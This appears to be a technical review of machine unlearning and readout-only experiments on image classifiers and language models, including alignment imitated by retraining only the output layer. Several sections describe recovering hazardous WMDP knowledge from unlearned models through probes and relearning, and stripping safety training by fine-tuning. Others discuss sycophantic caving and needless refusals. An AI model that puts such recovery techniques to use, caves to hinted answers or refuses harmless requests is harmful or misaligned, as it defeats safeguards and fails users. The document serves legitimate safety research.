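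A result of zero restoration is open to a similar doubt. Jang and colleagues count EU-K, which retrains the last K layers from random weights, as effective deletion because its accuracy on birds stayed at 0%. But EU-K leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, and Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI of 0.901 after retraining the last five layers of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The earlier layers may still contain features of the forgotten class that the retrained layers don't use.

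### A hundred classes of ImageNet

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made a ResNet-50 forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared hidden states using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures relative to one another. Identical arrangements score 100%. Every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the reference.

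Pseudo-labelling, which trains the model to give each forgotten picture the label of its next-best guess, did best among the methods that used no retained data. Test accuracy fell to 1.0% on the forgotten classes and was 76.9% on the others, where the reference model scored 75.6%. On a separate set of pictures of household and office objects, its hidden states were 91.6% similar to the reference model's, but the original model's were already 89.8% similar before any unlearning. Kim and colleagues also compared running the same methods on the whole network and on the last layer alone. The hidden states were very similar and the output scores differed little, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results on a much larger task.

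Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn failed in the opposite way. They left hidden states that were at most about 10% similar to the reference's, and accuracy on the retained training pictures fell from 80% to between 11% and 20%. On CIFAR-10, random labels and SalUn had barely changed the body. The difference may be due partly to scale and partly to the data, because Kim and colleagues ran these methods without any pictures of retained classes.

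Similarity to the original model is only limited evidence of retained knowledge, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while the reference starts from random ones. Even two networks trained separately on the same data would differ somewhat. A method could therefore remove the 100 classes completely and still produce a body closer to the original than to the reference. Training a second reference with a different random seed would show how much of the distance between the unlearned model and the reference to expect from separate training alone.

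When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes, the original and the reference were still 88% similar, because a model can learn much the same features from ImageNet's other classes. They therefore also tried removing the classes most similar to those in the test pictures. As they raised the number of these classes from 100 to 300, the output scores for pseudo-labelling stayed high, but its hidden states became less and less similar to the reference's.

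### Recovery without real pictures

A new readout trained on labelled pictures of the forgotten class might learn a new category instead of recovering an old one. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri try to avoid this by retraining the readout without real pictures. They generate random vectors the size of a hidden state and classify them with the unlearned model's readout. For each retained class, they keep the vectors that the readout assigns to it most confidently as examples of that class. They relabel the least confidently assigned vectors as the forgotten class, on the theory that these lie near boundaries where the class used to be. Then they train the readout on the labelled vectors and test it on real photographs.

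In ResNet-18 models made to forget a single CIFAR-10 class, retraining the readout raised accuracy on that class from zero or a few per cent to an average of 80.9% for SalUn, 95.2% for DELETE and 96.2% for Bad Teacher. Accuracy recovered this much even though the readout saw no pictures of the class during this training. The same procedure gave only 32.7% for the reference model, 33.2% for SCRUB and 23.1% for NegGrad+.

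So a reference is still needed even when real pictures are left out. The reference's score probably comes from how the procedure chooses its examples. The procedure teaches the readout to assign the forgotten label when confidence is low, and pictures of an unfamiliar class tend to produce low confidence. Dehghani and colleagues observed that pictures of a forgotten class got much lower confidence than correctly classified pictures of other classes. Testing the new readout on pictures from another class, absent from all the training, would show how far it recognises the forgotten class and how far it only detects unfamiliar pictures.

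Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and retained accuracy into a relearning score and subtract the reference's score for the same class. They warn that a high score with a difference near zero is not evidence of anything left over from the forgotten class. Their main table gives the largest difference across classes, which can misrepresent a method as a whole. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning has a largest difference of +0.18, although its average recovery, 32.0%, is slightly below the reference's. Results also vary between datasets. On CIFAR-100, SalUn recovered to 35.7%, well below the reference's 46.7%. The procedure also lowered the reference's retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost eight points.

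### Methods that change the body

Two of these groups designed unlearning methods meant to pass their own recovery tests. Jeon and colleagues' method, COLA, first trains the body to draw the hidden states of each retained class into a tight cluster. It uses no pictures of the forgotten class, so nothing holds that class's hidden states together, and they fall into the other clusters. COLA then adds a new readout and trains the whole network on the retained classes.

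On CIFAR-10, COLA's IDI was 0.010, and the 2% recovery test gave an accuracy similar to the reference's. Test accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the reference. On ImageNet, with five classes forgotten, the IDI was 0.040 after just under three hours of training, while the reference took 44 hours. COLA did less well in other settings. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%, and the reference had 79.5%. For a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, COLA took 116 minutes and fine-tuning a new reference took 91, so there was no reason to prefer COLA in that case.

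Gao and colleagues instead compute the readout from the body's hidden states. They set each row of W to the average hidden state of its class, centred and rescaled, and hold the rows fixed while an ordinary unlearning method trains the body. After each epoch they recompute the rows, which takes one extra pass over the data. Training can no longer hide a class by reversing its row, so the output changes only if the hidden states do.

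Much of the apparent forgetting disappears when the readout is retrained. After random-label training to forget one CIFAR-10 class, the model recognised none of the forgotten pictures with its existing readout, but 80.7% with a new one. UNSIR worked much better. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 12.9% with the existing readout and only 31.2% with a new one trained on the full data, and accuracy on the other classes fell by about two points to 91.8%. Gao and colleagues describe the new readout's scores as consistently below the reference's, but their results show this for only 19 of the 30 combinations of method and task.

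UNSIR's 31.2% is also far below the reference's 77.4%, which makes r about −2.8. That is too low if the aim is to match a model that never saw the class, but an advantage if the aim is to make the class hard to relearn. Even so, a linear readout trained on enough labelled pictures still correctly classifies almost a third of the class's pictures.

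## Experiments on language models made to forget facts

Researchers have run a version of the recovery test on language models made to forget facts, but no published study seems to have run the readout-only baseline. The researchers recovered forgotten answers from the hidden states of most of the models. However, they did not compare these models with a reference model, and in image classifiers that comparison changed the meaning of many results.

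### The benchmarks and the methods

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE does the same with real text, including BBC news articles from after August 2023. It measures how closely a model's continuation of an article's opening matches the original, and whether its answers to questions about the articles contain the right keywords. WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, tests for facts that models learned in pretraining.

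A TOFU or MUSE model learns its facts in a short extra round of training, so a researcher can make a reference model by repeating that round without the forget set. Making a reference model for WMDP would require repeating the entire pretraining.

NPO treats the forget-set answers as rejected replies, and SimNPO does the same without comparing the model to its starting version. RMU disrupts the hidden states of forget-set text by steering them toward a random direction.

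### A new readout at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate copy of the readout for every layer of each unlearned model, using 80% of the forget questions, and then used each trained copy to generate answers to the other 20%. To generate each token, they ran the body up to the chosen layer, used the new readout to pick a token from that layer's hidden state, and appended it to the text. This is the recovery test with a copied readout, run on a shortened body for every layer before the last.

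| | TOFU | MUSE News | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 2 7B | Zephyr 7B |
| Forget material | 400 questions about 20 authors | 100 articles, 100 questions | Questions without their answer options |
| Methods | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Score | Share of answers that imply the true one | Word overlap with the true text | Grade from a language model |

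Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SURE is designed to make forgetting survive when developers round the weights to save memory. Adding SAM to NPO makes relearning harder.

On TOFU, almost every unlearning method left more of the forgotten answers readable in the hidden states than in the model's own output. On MUSE, the methods NPO, SURE and SAM cut the score for continuing articles from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but new readouts on several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text. On questions about the articles, new readouts on the final layers scored higher than each model's own output. Unlearning had suppressed these answers less, since the models' outputs still scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. On WMDP, the outputs of the models trained with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored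 close to zero, but new readouts still recovered substantial hazardous content.

One MUSE question asks in which year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. The NPO model gave 2004, the SimNPO model 2000 and the SAM model 2001, but for all three a new readout on layer 28 answered 2005. (The layers of Llama 2 7B run from 0 to 31.)

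Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress knowledge mainly by making the readout insensitive to it, which their theorem allows. The example doesn't establish this, because any of the three layers between layer 28 and the readout could have changed 2005 to 2004. Comparing the old readout with a new one on layer 31 alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

There is also evidence that the body is partly responsible. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, kept the unlearned weights fixed and added a phrase to each prompt telling the model to focus on certain words of the question. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. They tried different sets of words in turn, so some of these answers may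 have been correct by chance. But when an unchanged readout produces the right answer to a reworded prompt, its rows for the answer's words must still work. The original prompt must have led the body to a hidden state that favoured other words.

### Shared authors, a missing reference and a large readout

Reisizadeh and colleagues don't say whether their split keeps authors or articles apart. If they split TOFU's 400 questions at random, the new readout saw about 16 answers about each author before it had to answer the other four. We can work out what this would do. With plain gradient descent, the new readout is

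W = W₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ·hᵢᵀ,

where W₀ is the copied readout, hᵢ is the hidden state at training position i, and cᵢ is a vector with a positive entry for the correct token and negative entries for all others. On a new question with hidden state h, the logit of token y therefore changes by Σᵢ cᵢ(y)·(hᵢ·h). So the new readout favours words that were correct for training questions with similar hidden states. Questions that name the same author probably have similar hidden states, so words from that author's other answers, such as a home town or a book title, become more likely whether or not the body still holds the fact in question.

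Retraining may therefore have taught the new readout some of the TOFU answers it seemed to recover. The same may be true of WMDP, where Deeb and Roger had to filter out questions that drew on the same information. This is less of a problem for the news articles. If the 100 articles had the same 80/20 split, the new readout was continuing articles it had never trained on, and the exact wording of one article is hard to guess from 80 others. This makes the verbatim result the most convincing in the study.

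The more serious problem is that Reisizadeh and colleagues probed the original and unlearned models but report no probe of a reference model that never saw the forget set, so r can't be calculated. A new readout may beat the old one because the body retained the answers, because the new readout learned what such answers look like, or both. On TOFU the second effect could be large. Yang and Yeung tested a model retrained without the forgotten authors and found that it predicted answers about them far more easily than answers to entirely new questions.

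The stag-party question has the same problem. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which Llama 2 very likely learned in pretraining, so a model that had never read the article might well guess the year. The NPO model's answer was also close, since Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time and only the last digit was wrong.

The readout is also very large for the amount of training data. In Llama-3.2-1B it has about 263 million weights, while TOFU provides 320 training questions (80% of the forget set). MUSE provided 80 training questions, with answers of a few keywords each. Those answers probably contain fewer tokens in total than the 4,096 entries of the hidden state, in which case a linear readout can generally fit any answers, even random ones. Success on the training questions would therefore not be evidence that the model retained the facts, and only the held-out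 questions could provide it.

There are only 80 held-out questions on TOFU and 20 on MUSE. With 80 questions, a score of 27% has a standard error of about five points. Unlearning itself lowered the output score on TOFU by only 4 to 11 points, from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 22.4%, so a difference would be hard to detect. Reisizadeh and colleagues stopped training after three epochs without improvement, but they do not describe a third set of questions for measuring that improvement. If they used the held-out questions, the scores are somewhat too high.

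The study gives good reason to think that unlearned models still carry some forgotten text in their hidden states, but it can't establish how much. For TOFU and MUSE, the missing comparison would take few resources. A researcher could fine-tune a model without the forget set, keep all the questions about one author or article on the same side of the split, and rerun the same probes.

### Training the body against new readouts

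Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method, PARS, that tries to remove what their probes find. It minimises

L_forget + α·L_retain − β·L_probe,

where L_probe is the average loss of readouts trained to reproduce forget-set text from four of the model's layers. The readouts get as good as they can at extracting the text, and the body then changes to make them fail. After PARS, the readout on layer 28 answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies", and the model's own output was 2012.

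The paper's summary overstates the measured gains. It describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but 13.0% of the forgotten answers are still correct in the results. It also states that PARS reduced verbatim recall after relearning by 61% compared with SAM, but the scores are 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a reduction of 35%.

A low probe score is weak evidence that a method works if the method was trained against the same kind of probe. Relearning is a more independent test, and its results are mixed. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, PARS scored 20.4% on TOFU, the same as plain NPO. On MUSE, PARS did better than NPO, with lower scores for continuing articles (26.8 against 41.5) and answering questions (45.3 against 50.1).

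### Why two probes disagree about RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, had already reported probes of every layer. Each probe was a linear classifier with four outputs, one per answer letter, trained on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and the paper concluded that the method does not merely hide the knowledge. The first version tested CUT, an early form of RMU that steered hidden states using the difference between a prompt describing the model as a novice in a subject and one describing it as an expert. CUT lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Deeb and Roger note that probes also do poorly on RMU models.

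Reisizadeh and colleagues found the reverse. RMU had the best multiple-choice score of the methods they compared, at 31.2% (lower is better), against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it was substantially more vulnerable than these two when a new readout generated free-form answers from the hidden states.

Both results can be right. A probe can predict the answer letter only if the body has compared the four options and marked the right one at a single position. RMU may disrupt that comparison and still leave enough in the hidden states to write a relevant answer to an open question. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore call their test strictly stronger, but the two tests use different questions and different scores. Guessing gives 25% on the letter probe, but nobody knows what score the language model used as a grader would give a model without the hazardous knowledge. The grader gives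 partial credit, and a readout trained on many biology answers could learn to write plausible ones. A fairer comparison would use the new readout to rank the full text of the four options by probability, which keeps the 25% baseline without relying on letters.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured how short a prompt can be, relative to a passage, and still make the model output that passage exactly. Hazardous text was harder to extract from the RMU model than from the original, and RMU did better than NPO overall. This further complicates the ranking, because whether RMU or NPO hides more depends on how the researcher tries to extract the text.

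### Unlearning through the last layers

A readout-only baseline for unlearning would apply a method such as NPO to the readout alone, as Gao and colleagues did with seven methods on image classifiers. The closest work on language models changes the output in other ways. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes methods that use an assistant model to offset the original model's logits. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trains the assistant to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's.

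When asked to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, this method reached a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model trained only on the retain set. The original model stayed intact, so a benchmark that compares only outputs can give pure suppression a nearly perfect score, even with a proper reference. But the assistant is a network with its own layers, so it is more powerful than a new readout.

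The small classifier that Thaker and colleagues used to block answers is closer in size to a final readout. On WMDP biology it did about as well as RMU, though they are cautious about this result because they used a modified training corpus.

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) tested a graded version of the baseline by limiting unlearning to some layers of the body. Their method raises the loss on the forget set, pushes the predictions away from the original model's, and trains on retain data as usual. It selects layers where the forget-set gradient is large compared with the retain-set gradient. In one experiment, they varied which layers of Llama-3.2-1B could change.

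The first two scores in the table measure word overlap with the true text when the model continues forget-set passages and when it answers questions about them. Lower is better for both. The privacy score comes from an attack designed to distinguish forget-set text from text the model was not trained on. It is (A − A_ref)/A, where A is the attack's AUROC on the model and A_ref is its AUROC on a reference model, so zero is best. The fourth score measures word overlap on retain-set questions, where higher is better. Ranjan and colleagues put all four on a scale of 0 to 10. The final column gives the drop in the first score as a fraction of the drop with the method's own choice of layers.

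| Layers trained | Passages | Answers | Privacy | Retained | Share of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 | 0 |
| One, at the end | 2.35 | 2.50 | 4.20 | 2.85 | 0.76 |
| Two, at the end | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.40 | 2.89 | 0.86 |
| Four, middle and late | 1.42 | 1.45 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 0.96 |
| Eight, mostly middle and late | 1.30 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 2.90 | 0.99 |
| First four only | 4.80 | 4.70 | 7.60 | 2.05 | 0.22 |
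| Chosen by the method | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 | 1 |

On these figures, training a single layer at the end of the network produced three quarters of the apparent forgetting. Nearly all the earlier layers still compute exactly what they did before, so a probe on one of them would recover as much information as it does from the original model. Training the first four layers produced little apparent forgetting and did the most damage to answers the model was meant to keep.

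This doesn't show what retraining only the readout would do. A transformer layer can draw on earlier positions in the text and apply a nonlinear function, which a readout can't, but the readout has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary. Either the layer or the readout could do better on a given forget set.

The figures also need checking before anyone relies on them. Ranjan and colleagues list identical scores for the original Llama-3.2-1B on four datasets with different passages and questions. The privacy score of 8.80 is hard to reconcile with their formula. It corresponds to 0.88, which would require the attack to have an AUROC of at most 0.12 on the reference model, whereas guessing gives 0.5. The ordering of the rows is plausible, but repeating the experiment may not reproduce the exact shares.

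### Retraining the whole model on other facts

A new readout can use only the information that reaches the hidden state on a given prompt. Suppose unlearning stops an early layer from detecting that a question is about the World Health Organization. The weights that would have supplied the year 1948 may be unchanged, but they no longer receive the input that triggers them. No readout can then recover the year from the hidden states, but retraining the whole model can repair the early layer.

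For this reason, Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. If Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, then U has removed the answer only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, meaning that the unlearned weights would look no different if the answer had been 1949.

Their recovery rates of at least 88% for facts from pretraining came from experiments on Llama 3 8B, which used 628 questions for retraining and 157 questions about other forgotten facts for each evaluation. In one experiment, they ran RMU so strongly on the dates of historical events that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr released with WMDP and recovered most of its lost accuracy. This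 largely settles the dispute over RMU, because it shows that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, even though a letter probe couldn't read it from the hidden states.

They also ran an experiment in which they knew which layers held the facts. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught it invented birthdays until it got 98% of them right. Then they froze the first half instead and trained the model to forget some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. The first half hadn't changed during unlearning, so it still held whatever it had learned. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%.

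This more powerful test is also more likely to teach the model the facts being tested. The effect can be large when the training and test material overlap, as in the relearning results for MUSE. After 75 steps on part of the forget set, the SimNPO model's score for continuing the articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The model that had never unlearned the articles scored only 56.3, so at least some of the rise must be new learning. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing on facts that the retraining data don't reveal.

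Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unrelated facts return together because unlearning adds one shared mechanism that suppresses all of them, so undoing it for some facts undoes it for the rest. To test this, they split WMDP at random into three parts, A, B and C, and unlearned them in stages. They trained the model first to forget A while keeping B and C, then to forget A and B while keeping C, and finally to forget all three. If each stage adds its own mechanism, retraining on C should no longer bring back A.

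That is roughly what happened. After ordinary RMU, retraining on questions from C raised accuracy on A to 43%. After the staged version, accuracy reached only 26%, about the level of guessing. The staged model also partly substitutes for the missing reference, because both models trained on the same questions from C and could have learned the same things about A from them. The 17-point difference therefore probably reflects knowledge that the ordinary RMU model still had and that retraining could easily recover, unless staged unlearning also makes a model harder to teach.

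The low score after staged unlearning doesn't prove that the facts were removed. When Qian and colleagues retrained the staged model on raw text corresponding to C instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A rose to 36%. Retraining on text for B raised it to 44%, compared with 31% after retraining on questions.

They also looked for the mechanism in a one-layer transformer with three tokens, a, b and r. Unlearning made the model's predictions after a and b uniform, which lowered accuracy on each from 0.91 to about 0.33. Retraining on b alone then raised accuracy on a to about 0.75 in the ordinary model, but to only 0.51 in the staged model. Giving the ordinary model the staged model's input vectors and readout barely changed the recovery, to 0.73. Giving it the staged model's attention weights lowered the recovery to 0.52, so in this network the resistance to recovery came almost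 entirely from the body. When they removed the attention layer, leaving only the input vectors and the readout, retraining on one token restored little or no accuracy on the other.

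## Experiments that imitate alignment training with the readout alone

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to make the base versions of Llama 2 behave like the chat versions by changing only the readout. Meta had pretrained both but had trained only the chat versions to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With the new readout, the base model matched the chat model on harmful requests but closed only about half of the gap on school mathematics.

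### A readout distilled from the chat model

Chen and colleagues froze the base body f and added a trainable matrix ΔW to the base readout W, so that the logits became (W + ΔW)·f(x). They ran the same text through the chat model and trained ΔW to minimise

KL(P_chat ‖ P_new) = Σ_k P_chat(k)·log[P_chat(k)/P_new(k)],

summed over all token positions, where k runs over the vocabulary. They preferred this distillation to fine-tuning on written answers because outside data might teach the readout things that the chat model had never learned.

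Chen and colleagues used four datasets, with separate questions for training and testing. AdvBench consists of harmful requests (421 for training, 100 for testing), GSM of school word problems (1,000 and 1,319), and TruthfulQA of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception (717 and 100). Toxigen tests whether a model produces toxic statements (1,000 and 2,800). The models wrote full replies. A GPT model graded the harmfulness of each AdvBench reply from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of replies graded 5. The TruthfulQA score is the share of replies that are both true and informative. In the table, s is again the share of the change that the new readout reproduces.

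| Base / new readout / aligned model | AdvBench harm rate | s | GSM accuracy | s | TruthfulQA | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.66 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.037 / 0.140 / 0.230 | 0.53 | 0.34 / 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.066 / 0.226 / 0.324 | 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 / 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.224 / 0.277 / 0.440 | 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.74 |
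| Qwen 3B | 0.29 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.638 / 0.670 / 0.723 | 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.74 |

In all four models, the new readout lowered the toxicity score on Toxigen from between 0.77 and 0.86 to zero, as full alignment did.

The Llama results on AdvBench are the best possible, with an average grade of 1.00. All 100 replies got the lowest mark for harmfulness, but a model that gives a harmful reply 3% of the time could still produce none in 100. Sample size matters more on TruthfulQA, where a score of 66% has a standard error of nearly five points, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.67 for the two Llama models may mean little. GSM has a much larger test set, and the new readout clearly fell short there. Qwen's value is the least certain, because full alignment raised its accuracy by only 8.5 points.

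### The bakery question

One GSM question shows what the new readout learned. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen, for a total of $694. The base Llama model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new readout, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by the number of dozens ($204, $160 and $330), but it added the results incorrectly and got $894. The chat model set out its working in much the same way and got $694.

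The retrained readout can't multiply, but it made the words that open a worked solution more probable, and the frozen body did the multiplication once those words were in the context. When Chen and colleagues compared the chat model's tokens with those the base model would have chosen after the same text, they found a 6 in the final sum where the base model preferred an 8. They take this as evidence that the chat model is better at combining information from the context. A general preference for certain words can't supply the right digit, because that digit varies from question to question. The hidden state has to carry it in a form that a linear readout can use.

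Two other examples fit this account. In a problem about an alarm clock, the base model got lost in a long chain of additions, but with the new readout it reached the correct total of 22 in three orderly steps. In the other problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model with the new readout wrote a tidy solution that ignored "three times" and gave 180 metres instead of 540.

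Chen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions position by position on 100 test examples. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, where the new readout removed nearly all of the difference. It removed less of the difference at later positions.

### Whether "superficial" is the right word

Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what a model can learn by restyling its tokens, without any change in how it relates them to one another. They then count whatever the new readout learns as superficial, which makes part of their conclusion true by definition. Refusing harmful requests requires telling them apart from others as well as adopting a style, and a linear readout can tell them apart only if the hidden state already separates them. So the AdvBench result is good evidence that the base models learned this separation in pretraining,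 at least for requests like those in AdvBench, but weaker evidence that safety is mostly a matter of style.

The training and test questions were different but came from the same datasets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the readout trained on every question that wasn't in the test. Chen and colleagues report no results on harmful requests from another collection or on jailbreaks, so the readout may have learned only what AdvBench requests look like.

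The teacher was the aligned chat model itself, which supplied a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Meta's own alignment data would have given the readout much less to learn from, so training only the readout on that data might not have produced the same behaviour. Through distillation, the readout can't learn more than the chat model knows, but it can still learn things the base model didn't know.

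AdvBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a readout that refused everything would also score 0.00. The GSM and TruthfulQA results rule this out if the same readout was used for all the tests, as the description of the training suggests. But a word problem is easy to tell apart from a request for a bomb recipe, and the readout might still refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it does.

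The values for GSM could be too low. Chen and colleagues trained the 131 million weights of Llama 2 7B's readout on about 3,000 questions at a single learning rate. More text or longer training might have brought the readout closer to the chat model, so 0.53 is better treated as a lower bound on what a readout can do rather than the share of mathematical improvement that is superficial.

Confining a change to one layer doesn't make it small, either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure of superficiality that ignores where in the model a change takes place. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

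C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ },

where P is any program that uses the model, including whatever prompt, training data or new weights it needs. Nobody can compute this minimum, but every program that works gives an upper bound. They found programs of as little as 151 kilobytes that adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to do well on some of their tasks, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following. Stored at two bytes per weight, Chen and colleagues' ΔW takes up 262 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much. It may compress to far less, but they didn't try, so their result can't yet support the claim that alignment adds little information.

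By the same measure, post-training can be a large change even if it teaches nothing new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a pretrained model can perform strongly on these tasks, but often only with programs that are megabytes to gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough.

### Moving the change to another model

ΔW works only with the body it was trained on, because another model's hidden states mean something different. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version that takes the base model's logits as input:

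l_chat − l_base = T·topk(l_base),

where topk keeps the k largest logits and sets the rest to zero. They trained T to imitate the 7B chat model and then attached it to the base 13B model, which has the same vocabulary. The harm rate fell from 0.80 to 0.00, GSM accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168, and the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.23 to 0.55, the same as with a readout made for the 13B model. This is good evidence that much of what the readout learns is general advice about which words to prefer. T is hardly a minimal change, though. With 32,000 tokens on each side it has about a billion entries, eight times as many as the 7B model's readout.

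They also used T to repair a chat model after fine-tuning had undone its safety training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to take on an obedient identity, as Zheng and colleagues also did, raised its harm rate from 0.00 to 0.96. Attaching T lowered the harm rate to 0.08, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 0.466 to 0.456.

This resembles a recovery test, but it can't show that the damaged model had kept its safety training, because T brings the chat model's refusals with it. T also reduced the harm rate to zero in the reference, the base 7B model, which never had any safety training. The base model did at least as well as the damaged model.

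### The same behaviour from a prompt

Base models can also refuse most AdvBench requests without any training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt made up of general instructions and three sample conversations. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant politely declines and suggests talking to someone. When Chen and colleagues gave their base models this prompt, the harm rate was 0.07 for Llama 2 7B, 0.05 for the 13B model and 0.10 for Mistral, slightly below the 0.12 Mistral reached with its new readout. They report no URIAL result for Qwen because it tended to end its reply at once. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues used to support the superficial alignment hypothesis gave a much higher harm rate of 0.84.

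The new readout did better than the prompt on the other tests. For Llama 2 7B, the readout scored 0.140 on GSM and 0.66 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.049 and 0.41 for the prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their method capturing superficial knowledge more fully. But the readout was also trained on 1,000 GSM questions and 717 TruthfulQA questions with the chat model as teacher, while the prompt contained three examples unrelated to either test. A fairer comparison would give the prompt worked examples from the same datasets.

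Lin and colleagues had developed URIAL by comparing base and aligned models token by token. They had an aligned model write a reply, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens on which the models differed were mostly words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". When asked for the smallest dog breed, the base model could supply "Chihuahua" once the reply had begun with "Thank you for asking! The".

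The count gives every token the same weight, although a single "cannot" can determine the whole reply. At later positions, the base model is also continuing a reply whose direction the aligned model has already set. The 77.7% figure is therefore evidence that the two models contain much the same knowledge, but it doesn't mean that alignment changed less than a quarter of the behaviour.

A prompt changes no weights, but it changes the hidden states at all later positions because the attention layers draw on it. Retraining the readout changes weights but leaves the hidden state at the first token of a reply exactly as it was. URIAL's success therefore shows that the base model already has the behaviour available, but it doesn't show whether alignment training changed the readout or some other part of the model.

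Prompts can bring out unwanted dispositions in the same way. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies caving, in which a model switches to an answer hinted at in the question. On questions where an aligned model caves, a base model's caving rate rose from 0.22 to 0.69 when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question. Fine-tuning a base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing such hints, made it cave at least as much as a model trained on 939,000 examples. A chat model may therefore cave even if its developers didn't train it to. Before attributing caving to the preference data, it is useful to compare the chat model with a base model that has seen a few turns of chat.

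### Editing the readout without training it

Aligned models still make mistakes, such as refusing harmless requests, and He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, correct some of these with a temporary change at the readout. For each of many prompts, they take a good and a bad reply, for example a helpful answer and a needless refusal. They run the model on both and subtract the final hidden states of the good reply from those of the bad one. After removing the average difference, they find the few directions, at most eight, along which the differences vary most. With these directions as the columns of V, the model computes the logits for the first token of its reply as

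z = W·(I − α·V·Vᵀ)·h.

An α of 1 removes the part of h that lies along V, and a larger α reverses it. The ordinary readout produces all later tokens. The method needs no gradient training. He and colleagues choose α and the number of directions using a separate set of development prompts.

They tested it on three kinds of error in three models. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, along with those from DPO training with LoRA on the same pairs of replies.

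| Qwen3-4B (%) | Unmodified | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 57.3 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 70.5 | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| Needless tool calls | 97.8 | 52.9 | 92.8 |
| Needed tool calls made | 99.7 | 80.9 | 99.6 |
| Correct answers despite user pressure | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 |

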